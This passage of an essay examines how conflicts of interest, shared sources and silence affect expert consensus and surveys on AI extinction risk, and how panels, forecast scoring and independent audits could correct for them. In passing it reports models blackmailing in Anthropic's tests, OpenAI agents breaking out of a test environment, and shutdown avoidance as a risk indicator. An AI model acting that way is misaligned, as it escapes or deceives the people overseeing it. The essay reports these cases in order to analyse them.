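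The laboratories profit when investors expect rapid progress, so this pattern is what we would expect if financial interest influenced their staff's forecasts. But their staff also see new models months before academics do, and recent events have been closer to the faster forecasts. The interviewees were less divided on risk, with 20 of the 25 naming the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent dangers.

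The medians in the table also fit poorly with a purely financial explanation. They are highest among safety leaders, many of whom could earn far more at a company building AI. But many of these leaders chose the work because they were already worried, so surveying them is a poor way to find out whether the safety movement is right.

### Who pays for the surveys

The surveyors are interested parties too. AI Impacts has received much of its money from AI safety funders, including Coefficient Giving. Field wrote the 2025 survey while on a fellowship that trains people to work on AI's dangers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023, supported the survey of national security experts. On the other side, the UCL team's account appeared on the website of Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded programme. A centre for responsible innovation has more work to do if people are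 concerned about the harms of AI already in use.

Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so researchers have little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to respondents. Grace also argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it for a funder. This is a persuasive case that funding doesn't distort the answers, but it is less persuasive about the choice of questions. Funders who worry about extinction are more likely to pay for a survey that asks about it, which can affect which numbers the public hears even if everyone involved is honest.

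Thomas Dietterich is a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies. He was invited to take part in the survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. According to Grace's FAQ, half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

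Dietterich has a point about suggestion, since asking for a number implies that the answer is not zero. But the only way to learn what probability researchers give to extinction is to ask them. The surveyors could measure the effect of suggestion by asking the same question about a far less plausible cause of extinction. If researchers also gave that cause a 5 percent chance, their figure for AI would mean very little.

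The Forecasting Research Institute also depends heavily on funding from Coefficient Giving, yet it published the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, which is awkwardly low for a funder committed to work on catastrophic risks. Publishing that estimate is better evidence of the institute's independence than a promise to be independent would be.

Shendruk objects more fundamentally that all these figures are hunches, and that averaging them only produces another hunch. Grace partly agrees, calling the estimates rough and probably not very reliable, but argues that every policy on AI relies on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. This is a fair reason for a government to investigate the danger, but a poor one for choosing different policies for risks of 5 and 10 percent, since a change of wording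 was enough to produce that difference.

### When language models repeat the surveys

Published estimates can create agreement that the surveys did not find. Kauk put AI Impacts' first direct question to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The surveyed researchers' answers varied five times as much.

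Kauk thinks the chatbots' answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, so agreement among them may not show that the matter is nearly settled. Eighteen percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The companies that train the models also influence their answers. Models released from March 2026 onwards gave more similar answers than older ones did, perhaps because they were trained on more of the same texts.

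More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates. Kauk considers whether they are beginning to understand their own abilities, but the data can't separate this from differences in training. One way to find out would be to train a model without any published estimates and ask it the same question.

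## How much weight a consensus of interested parties deserves

Kauk's 241 language models gave similar answers about extinction, but few people would count them as 241 independent sources, because they learned from many of the same texts. Human experts also read the same papers, and many of them gain from being believed or lose by speaking up. Interest, shared sources and silence each weaken the evidence in a different way, so it helps to estimate their effects separately. The inputs in all the worked examples are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for AI, and different inputs would give different results.

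### What one interested speaker adds

A statement is evidence for a claim if people are more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false.

Suppose a listener starts with a 10 percent estimate, called the *prior*, that an AI system is dangerous. A safety organisation then warns about the system. The organisation would warn about a dangerous system with probability 0.9 and, because warnings bring in donations, about a safe one with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

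Suppose 100 of 1,000 such systems are dangerous. The organisation would warn about 90 of the dangerous systems and 540 of the 900 safe ones. Of its 630 warnings, 90 would be right, so a warning raises the listener's estimate of the chance that a system is dangerous from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

Now suppose the warning comes from an engineer who will lose their job over it. Many engineers would keep quiet about a real danger, so the probability of a warning is only 0.5 if the system is dangerous. But very few would give up their job over a safe system, so the probability is 0.05 if it is safe. Engineers would then warn about 50 dangerous systems and 45 safe ones, so a warning raises the estimated probability of danger to about 53 percent. Engineers would report fewer of the dangerous systems than the organisation does, but their warnings are much better evidence.

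A warning carries no information if the organisation is equally likely to issue it whether or not the system is dangerous. If 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous and the organisation warns about each system with probability 0.9, it will warn about 90 dangerous systems and 810 safe ones. Ten percent of its warnings will be right, which matches the listener's prior. The estimate would fall below 10 percent only if the organisation were more likely to warn about a safe system than a dangerous one. A wish for donations gives it no reason to do that, so self-interest can make a warning uninformative but can't make it evidence of safety.

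The prior has to come from somewhere other than the consensus being weighed. A listener who took the 10 percent prior from a survey of AI researchers, and then raised it because some of the same researchers signed a public letter, would be counting those researchers' opinions twice.

### Statements against interest

American courts usually exclude second-hand testimony, but they admit some statements that could have cost the absent speaker money or led to their prosecution, because people rarely say such things unless they believe them.

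That is a reason to trust the speaker's sincerity, but the speaker may still be wrong. An honest engineer who judges systems correctly only 60 percent of the time will issue warnings for 60 percent of dangerous systems and 40 percent of safe ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as for the organisation that wants donations. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic, so it is hard to doubt that he meant what he said. How much his warning should change anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on how well he, or anyone, can foresee it.

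The same speaker can provide both weak and strong evidence. The safety organisation in the first example would fail to warn about 10 of the 100 dangerous systems and 360 of the 900 safe ones. If it examines a system and declares it safe, the estimated chance that the system is dangerous drops from 10 percent to under 3 percent. A listener who ignored everything the organisation said because it benefits from alarm would miss its most informative statements.

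A statement can also seem more damaging to the speaker's interests than it is. A company that calls its own technology dangerous may lose a cautious customer but impress an investor, so the listener has to consider what effect the company expected. An admission that a safety method failed, or that a competitor's model is safer, is harder to explain as salesmanship.

### How many sources there really are

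When several people estimate the same quantity, their individual mistakes partly cancel in the average. Mistakes that they share don't cancel. Suppose that *n* people are equally accurate and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If one person's error has variance σ², the variance of the average is σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. With *k* fully independent people it would be σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of sources*:

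*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

This is the simplest case of a result by Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller set of independent ones. The reduction can be drastic:

| People asked | Effective number if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
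| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,580 | 1,580 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/ρ, however many people take part. A survey with 1,580 respondents therefore counts as about 10 independent opinions at a correlation of 0.1, and about 3 at 0.3. The large sample is still useful for finding out what the field thinks, but it is only slightly better than a sample of 100 for judging whether the field is right.

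Asking a different group helps far more. Suppose the errors of ten outsiders also have a correlation of 0.3 with one another but are unrelated to those of the 1,580. The ten outsiders are then worth 2.7 independent sources, which brings the total to about 6. The listener has to average each group separately and then combine the two averages, because the ten outsiders would hardly count in a simple average of all 1,590 people.

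The correlation in the formula is between errors, not answers. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) points out that two people who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. So agreement alone doesn't show that anyone copied. Shared errors don't require copying either. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share some information. A mistake in a paper they had all read would correlate their errors.

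A single survey question isn't enough to estimate ρ, because an error that raises every response by 5 points doesn't change how spread out the responses are. Estimating ρ takes many questions whose correct answers later become known. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament offers a hint, since superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress, but errors about mathematics contests may not resemble errors about extinction.

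The formula also treats the shared error as equally likely to be too high or too low. Money and selection can push everyone's estimates in the same direction, and adding respondents doesn't correct for that. If a scale reads two kilograms too high, weighing a suitcase a thousand times and averaging the results will still give an answer that is two kilograms too high.

### What silence adds

Companies and movements often cite the absence of critics as well as the number of supporters. Suppose again that the prior for an unsafe system is 10 percent, and that no employee has criticised the system in public. Contracts and career worries keep many people quiet, so the probability of seeing no dissent is 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.7 if it is not. The silence lowers the estimate only to about 8 percent. In a company where dissent is free and somebody would almost certainly object to an unsafe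 system, the figures might be 0.9 and 0.1, and the same silence would lower the estimate to about 1 percent.

Silence from people who have not tested a system is weak evidence that it is safe, even if they are free to speak, because they may not have noticed its faults. The first company's 0.7 probability of silence about an unsafe system could arise if employees notice half of all serious faults and one of them goes public 60 percent of the time when they do. Someone would then speak up in 30 percent of cases where the system is unsafe. If the company removed every penalty and everyone who noticed a fault reported it, that share would rise to 50 percent, but silence would still lower the estimated chance that the system is unsafe only to about 6 percent.

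When a company punishes its critics, their silence is weak evidence that a system is safe, but the penalties can make an objection stronger evidence that it is unsafe. In the first company, critics object to 10 percent of safe systems and 30 percent of unsafe ones, so a public objection raises the estimated chance that a system is unsafe from 10 percent to 25 percent. If harsh penalties also deter people with a weak case, so that critics object to only 1 percent of safe systems but still 30 percent of unsafe ones, one objection raises the estimate to about 77 percent.

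### What company money does to research results

Medical researchers have measured how results differ when a company with something to sell pays for the study. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review of medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

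Standard checks of method did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them, and more often reported satisfactory blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often. A sponsor can also influence the answer before the trial begins in ways these checks would not reveal, for example by comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one.

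It is tempting to read 1.27 as a discount that people can apply to any sponsored claim. But a risk ratio is not a likelihood ratio. Suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that an independent study favours 70 percent of the drugs that work and 20 percent of those that don't. A favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. If sponsorship makes favourable results 1.27 times as common overall, the ratio could change in several ways:

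- If they become 1.27 times as common for both kinds of drug, the likelihood ratio is still 3.5 and no discount is due.
- If all the extra favourable results are for useless drugs, the ratio falls to about 1.6.
- If they are all for drugs that work, perhaps because companies run larger trials that detect real effects, the ratio rises to about 4.7.

Cochrane attributes the gap to bias, which suggests that some discount is due, but 1.27 alone can't show how large it should be.

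The size of the gap also depends on which conclusions one counts. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a paper on how non-experts can choose between experts, cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The nonprofit-sponsored reports were therefore almost eight times as likely to reach an unfavourable conclusion, but the company-sponsored reports were only about 1.5 times as likely to avoid one (95 percent against 62 percent).

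Nobody seems to have produced a similar figure for AI. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to more than 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 2 percent of papers without funding. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another, which could make their errors more correlated. The paper mentions an earlier finding that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had an author with financial ties to large technology companies.

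Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked at 58,687 papers on language processing. About 28 percent had at least one author affiliated with a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. They treat every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but point out that having a conflict does not mean acting on it. Both studies show how much research could be affected by company money, but neither measured whether the results favoured the companies.

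The medical figures would be a poor substitute for measuring the effect of interests on AI research. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, and other researchers can usually run a similar trial without the company's money. A forecast of catastrophe has no result yet, and few outsiders have the developer's level of access to a new model. It is also unclear which results would count as "favourable", since Anthropic's blackmail tests showed its models behaving badly but suited its message. The medical evidence does show that interests can affect research that passes the usual checks. To measure the effect in AI, researchers could compare developers' safety tests with outsiders' tests of the same models.

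### Whether followers add weight

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a non-expert can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts take each side, their credentials, their interests, and their track records. He suggests that track records may be the best of these. Today only a specialist can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. Forecasts of what AI models will be able to do next year can be checked in the same way, but forecasts of extinction cannot.

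Goldman doubts that a view deserves more weight just because more people hold it. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose the guru's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a 10 percent estimate to 25 percent. To account for a follower's agreement, the listener multiplies by a second ratio, which is the probability that the follower agrees when the guru is right divided by the probability that the follower agrees when the guru is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so the second ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 25 percent. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80 percent of the time whether or not the guru is right. But if a colleague checks the reasoning and agrees 80 percent of the time when the guru is right and 40 percent when the guru is wrong, the second ratio is 2, so the combined ratio is 6 and the estimate rises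 to 40 percent.

The philosopher David Coady disputes the general principle. His *When experts disagree* (2007) defends siding with the larger number of experts in some cases, because followers may know whom to follow. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, give the example of weather forecasts, where people who would make bad meteorologists can still be good judges of meteorologists. Alexandra's 2014 review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now* applies this to climate change, arguing that even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for the central finding, they are well placed to recognise which colleagues are competent. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a follower who double-checks an answer, or checks that its source is reliable, also adds support.

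Barnett replies to Lackey with an example about students taking a logic exam. Chad copies Beth's answer because he has decided that she is good at logic. If an observer didn't know about that decision, they learn of it from Chad's answer and have a reason to trust Beth more. If the observer already knew, the copied answer adds nothing, and they would have had just as much reason to trust Beth if Chad had missed the exam. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing when the observer could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already counted.

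This settles most of the dispute. Coady and Lackey are right that a follower's judgement can be evidence, but Goldman is right that a follower's agreement often isn't. If Beth is right 80 percent of the time, and Chad rejects half her wrong answers and none of her right ones, the answers they agree on are right 89 percent of the time. If Chad accepts all her answers, the figure stays at 80 percent.

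Barnett also shows that people can duplicate one another's judgments without any contact. In another example, Dawn judges from a chick's head movements that it is female, while millions of other people judge from how it walks that it is male. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and everyone applies their method correctly. An observer should be undecided, because the millions are all relying on one method, which is no more accurate than Dawn's. If a thousand AI researchers extend the same graph of past progress to forecast when machines will match people, they may likewise provide little more than one forecast.

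The more than 1,000 employees who asked the US government to help pace AI development are harder to assess. Someone who joined Anthropic because of Dario Amodei's views, and still holds them, adds little to what Amodei has already said. An employee who arrived doubtful, tested the models and was persuaded adds more. The number of signatures doesn't show how many signers are of each kind.

### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

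In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Miller objects that Goldman's approach undervalues teamwork. Scientists who divide up a problem and criticise one another's results depend heavily on one another, but they may reach a better answer than they would alone. Miller therefore looks for the best explanation of the agreement as a whole. The experts may agree because they know something, but they may also have been lucky, shared a mistake, or decided to present a united front.

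In 1956, American geneticists signed a National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about how much exposure was safe. According to the historical work Miller cites, they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation, each of which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

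- **Social calibration.** The experts mean the same thing by what they agree on and accept the same standards of evidence.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree have different backgrounds, perspectives and financial ties.

A thought experiment shows why varied evidence isn't enough to make a consensus trustworthy. Suppose that studies of populations and studies of smoke chemistry both suggest that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and we then learn that tobacco companies paid for all of them. The results have not changed, but the companies' influence now explains the agreement better than the researchers' knowledge does.

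Diversity doesn't guarantee the right answer either. For about 30 years, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when bacteria caused most of them. Miller describes several unrelated pressures that all favoured the wrong answer. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients kept taking than they would have from a single course of antibiotics.

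The agreement among four heads of AI laboratories in September 2026 meets Miller's conditions poorly. They run competing companies, but all of them profit from AI, and "slowing down" can mean anything from admitting outside evaluators to halting training. Agreement on a narrower claim, that AI which builds AI is a special concern, meets the conditions better. Amodei, Arvind Narayanan and most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed share this view, although they have different employers and differ in how close they think catastrophe is. They read some of the same work, but their agreement should carry more weight than a longer list of names from one company.

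### The same test for both sides

Someone might object that all this commits the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its tail. The dream gave chemists no reason to accept or reject the structure, since they could test it.

It is reasonable to discount what interested speakers say when they ask to be taken at their word. If Nvidia's chief executive says, without giving evidence, that a slowdown would be a disaster, his interest is a reason to trust the claim less. If he presents evidence that Chinese companies would keep racing, listeners can check it, and his interest matters much less. It still matters somewhat because he chose what to present, which is a reason to look for what he left out, but not to reject the evidence he gave.

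A more serious objection is that people can dismiss anyone by inventing an interest for them. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what people should do when all the experts may have biases or interests that differ from their own, and suggests that this is usually the case.

To justify discounting a statement, a critic has to name the speaker's interest and say how much more often that interest would lead someone to make the statement when it is false. A book contract and a chip company's revenue are both interests, but their effects may differ in strength. The critic also has to apply the same test to both sides.

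Suppose the listener again starts at 10 percent and hears two equally interested speakers. The first would warn with probability 0.9 if the system were dangerous and 0.6 if it were safe. The second would call the system safe with probability 0.9 if it were safe and 0.6 if it were dangerous. If the first warns, the second reassures, and neither influences the other, their statements cancel and the estimate stays at 10 percent.

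If the listener ignores the warning as self-serving but treats the reassurance as an admission against its maker's interest, with a probability of 0.5 if the system is safe and 0.05 if it is dangerous, the estimated probability of danger falls to about 1 percent. A listener who hears the same two statements but makes the opposite choice ends up at 53 percent. The estimates differ only because the two listeners questioned different parties' motives.

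The rule requires the same test for every speaker, but the results can differ. A speaker with more at stake, or a record of saying whatever serves its interests, may deserve a larger discount. But the listener should be able to say in advance how each possible statement would change the estimate. The safety organisation in the first example would warn 63 percent of the time, which raises the estimate to about 14 percent, and reassure 37 percent of the time, which lowers it to just under 3 percent. Weighted by how often each happens, the two results must average to the original 10 percent. Otherwise, the listener could change the estimate before hearing anything. Someone who takes Amodei's warnings as a sign that AI is harmless, and would take his reassurances the same way, has made an arithmetic mistake, whatever Amodei's motives are.

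## Methods for policymakers and research bodies

A ministry can use procedures that make interested parties' statements easier to check or less rewarding to slant, even though it can't work out a likelihood ratio for every adviser. Interested parties have ways around all of these procedures, and some of those workarounds are easier to block than others.

### Disclosing interests

Disclosure is the easiest procedure to carry out. Advisers list their employers, shares and grants, and readers decide how much to discount the advice. This works only if readers can judge this correctly and if having to disclose doesn't change the advice.

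*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) compared advice given with and without disclosure of how the adviser was paid. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer guessed high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when they did not have to reveal how they were paid, and about $24 when they did. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Perhaps the advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. The sums were small and the advisers had no reputation to protect, so professionals might behave better.

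Requiring advisers to disclose their interests is worthwhile because it lets others study how those interests affect advice. Cochrane could compare sponsored and independent drug trials only because the trial reports named the sponsors. For AI, a useful disclosure would cover shares in a laboratory, grants from a safety funder and any public position the adviser would be embarrassed to abandon. An adviser can still hide a serious interest by listing it among many trivial ones.

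### Panels with outsiders and published dissents

A panel can hear evidence from experts who have a stake in the outcome without letting them vote. The International Agency for Research on Cancer does this when it assesses whether something causes cancer.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs. Members with financial ties only to the company that made the drug voted in its favour about 63 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for members with no ties. Members who also had ties to competitors showed no such bias. The members weren't assigned their ties at random, so the ties may not have caused the whole difference, but the pattern suggests that a rule against one-sided ties would remove much of the bias and exclude fewer experts than a ban on all ties.

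That rule would work less well for AI, because someone who advises three competing laboratories has little reason to favour one of them but still gains if people expect AI to be powerful. An AI panel therefore needs members from outside the field with relevant expertise, such as accident investigators, statisticians and bank security staff. The group that wrote the first recombinant DNA rules, for example, lacked specialists in infection.

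A panel assessing AI risk should record each member's estimate before discussion starts and publish the full range, since a single figure can hide wide disagreement, as the 5 percent median in AI Impacts' survey did. The summary should include minority views because many people read only that part.

Whoever appoints the panel can still undermine it by choosing the members or narrowing the question. A government can make this harder by having one body write the question and another choose the members.

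### Weighting experts by their performance

*Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), by the mathematician Roger Cooke, sets out a way to weight experts by testing them. Each expert answers every question with a low figure, a median and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low figure and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one. Some are *seed questions*, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For example, a panel of AI experts might estimate how many security incidents a company recorded last quarter.

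The analyst then gives each expert two scores. *Calibration* measures how well the true answers fit the expert's ranges. In the long run, 5 percent of them should fall below the low figure, 45 percent between the low figure and the median, 45 percent between the median and the high figure, and 5 percent above it. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell in an interval and *p* the share that should have, the analyst calculates

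2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

adding up over the four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst approximates with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. *Informativeness* is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores.

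Here is an invented example with ten seed questions. The second column shows how many true answers fell in each of the four intervals, from lowest to highest.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 58% |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 41% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | Under 1% |

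Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them. Suppose A, B and C put the chance of a serious AI accident next year at 5, 20 and 60 percent. Their simple average is 28 percent, but their weighted average is 11 percent. If C had said zero instead of 60, the simple average would fall to 8 percent and the weighted average would still be 11 percent. C's overconfidence therefore hardly affects the weighted average, whether C's estimate is high or low.

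Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed 33 studies that used Cooke's method and tested the weights on seed questions they had set aside. In 26 of the studies, weighting by performance beat equal weighting on a score that combined calibration and informativeness. Performance weighting scored higher because it produced narrower ranges, while equal weighting was better calibrated on the questions set aside. Cooke was judging his own method, though others can check the data.

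Seed questions test experts' skill, but not on anything that closely resembles human extinction, and they can't guarantee honesty. An expert can answer them all sincerely, earn a large weight, and then slant their answer to the question policymakers care about, which nobody can check in time. The choice of seed questions also affects which experts get the most weight. Questions about next year's models favour laboratory staff, while questions about how quickly hospitals adopt software favour economists.

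### Scoring forecasts on near-term events

Scoring forecasts can penalize exaggeration when the outcome will become known. The *Brier score* is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 20 percent chance and says so can expect a score of 0.16. If the forecaster says 60 percent to get attention, the expected score doubles to 0.32.

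Scoring forecasts can expose errors, as it did when the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. But a company may accept a bad score if an exaggerated forecast helps it raise a billion dollars.

A forecast about 2100 can't be scored in time to help anyone. Organisers can instead look for *near-term indicators*, events in the next few years that should be more likely if the long-run danger is real. They can then ask each forecaster how much the event would change their long-run estimate, and publish the answers before the outcome is known. Otherwise, each side can say afterwards that it expected the result all along.

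### Sceptics and worried experts in the same project

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find such indicators. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change their minds.

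| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
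| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Many participants also said that the project's arguments were not why they had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well. The groups differed more over how fast the world can change and how far to trust an argument with many steps.

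One of the best cruxes the Forecasting Research Institute identified was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, and the lack of one would reassure the concerned group. Yet the institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap for the median pair of participants. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

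Beliefs often change this little in adversarial collaborations, in which scholars who disagree do research together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said their beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

A ministry can still use the result, because the project identified what each side would count as evidence. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world, and OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a test environment. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they have changed their minds as they said they would.

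Coefficient Giving paid for the project, and its staff helped find the concerned experts. A sponsor with worse intentions could choose weak representatives for the side it disagrees with. Letting each side nominate its own representatives would prevent that.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Forecasts and panels often rely on information from the companies, so outsiders need a way to check it. An outside audit is one way, but the auditor can become an interested party too.

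Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution every year. Auditors could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licences for false reports, but the plants chose and paid them. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

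The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, the old system continued. In the other, they made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, compared with the roughly 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings without warning.
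- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The changes cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

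This is unusually strong evidence, because the researchers compared the auditors' reports with separate measurements and assigned the systems at random. It doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, since the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe.

### Auditors for AI companies

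On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

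In December, the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

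These commitments look more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. Each company hires its own auditor, and the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised those objections and added that an auditor might assess controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and could gain from stricter qualifications, but anyone can check the objections against the two-page accord.

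The accord may also do less than Gujarat's old rules could, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant. An honest audit might change little at an AI company that faces no penalty for a bad result. Publishing the findings would help, since customers and insurers could then act on them.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. The laboratories could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition rules out bonuses for favorable results, but a company that chooses its evaluator could still hire a more lenient one the next year.

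Other proposals would put evaluators inside the companies. California's Assure Act would use third-party auditors, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). The federal SAFE AI Act, one of the three serious proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted in December, would use government evaluators.

Government evaluators don't need a company's repeat business, but they answer to the administration in office. Staff at the US government's centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Trump opposes "robust regulation", so a White House that saw the findings first might want to soften them. A future president who had campaigned on the danger of AI might want to make them sound more serious.

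A system closer to Gujarat's new one would collect a fee from every company, have an independent body assign the evaluators, and pay a second team to repeat a random sample of the tests. The second team could catch evaluators who exaggerated a danger as well as those who hid one. Whistleblower protection would let employees tell evaluators what the company had not shown them.

However, AI is harder to audit than a factory. Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in the first year, but few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, so auditors would be randomly assigned from a small pool. Pollution also has legal limits and standard instruments, while there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would evade its developer's control. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their filters that day. An AI company could give evaluators a more cautious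 version of its model, unless the evaluators have the right to test whichever version customers and employees are using.

### What technology assessment adds

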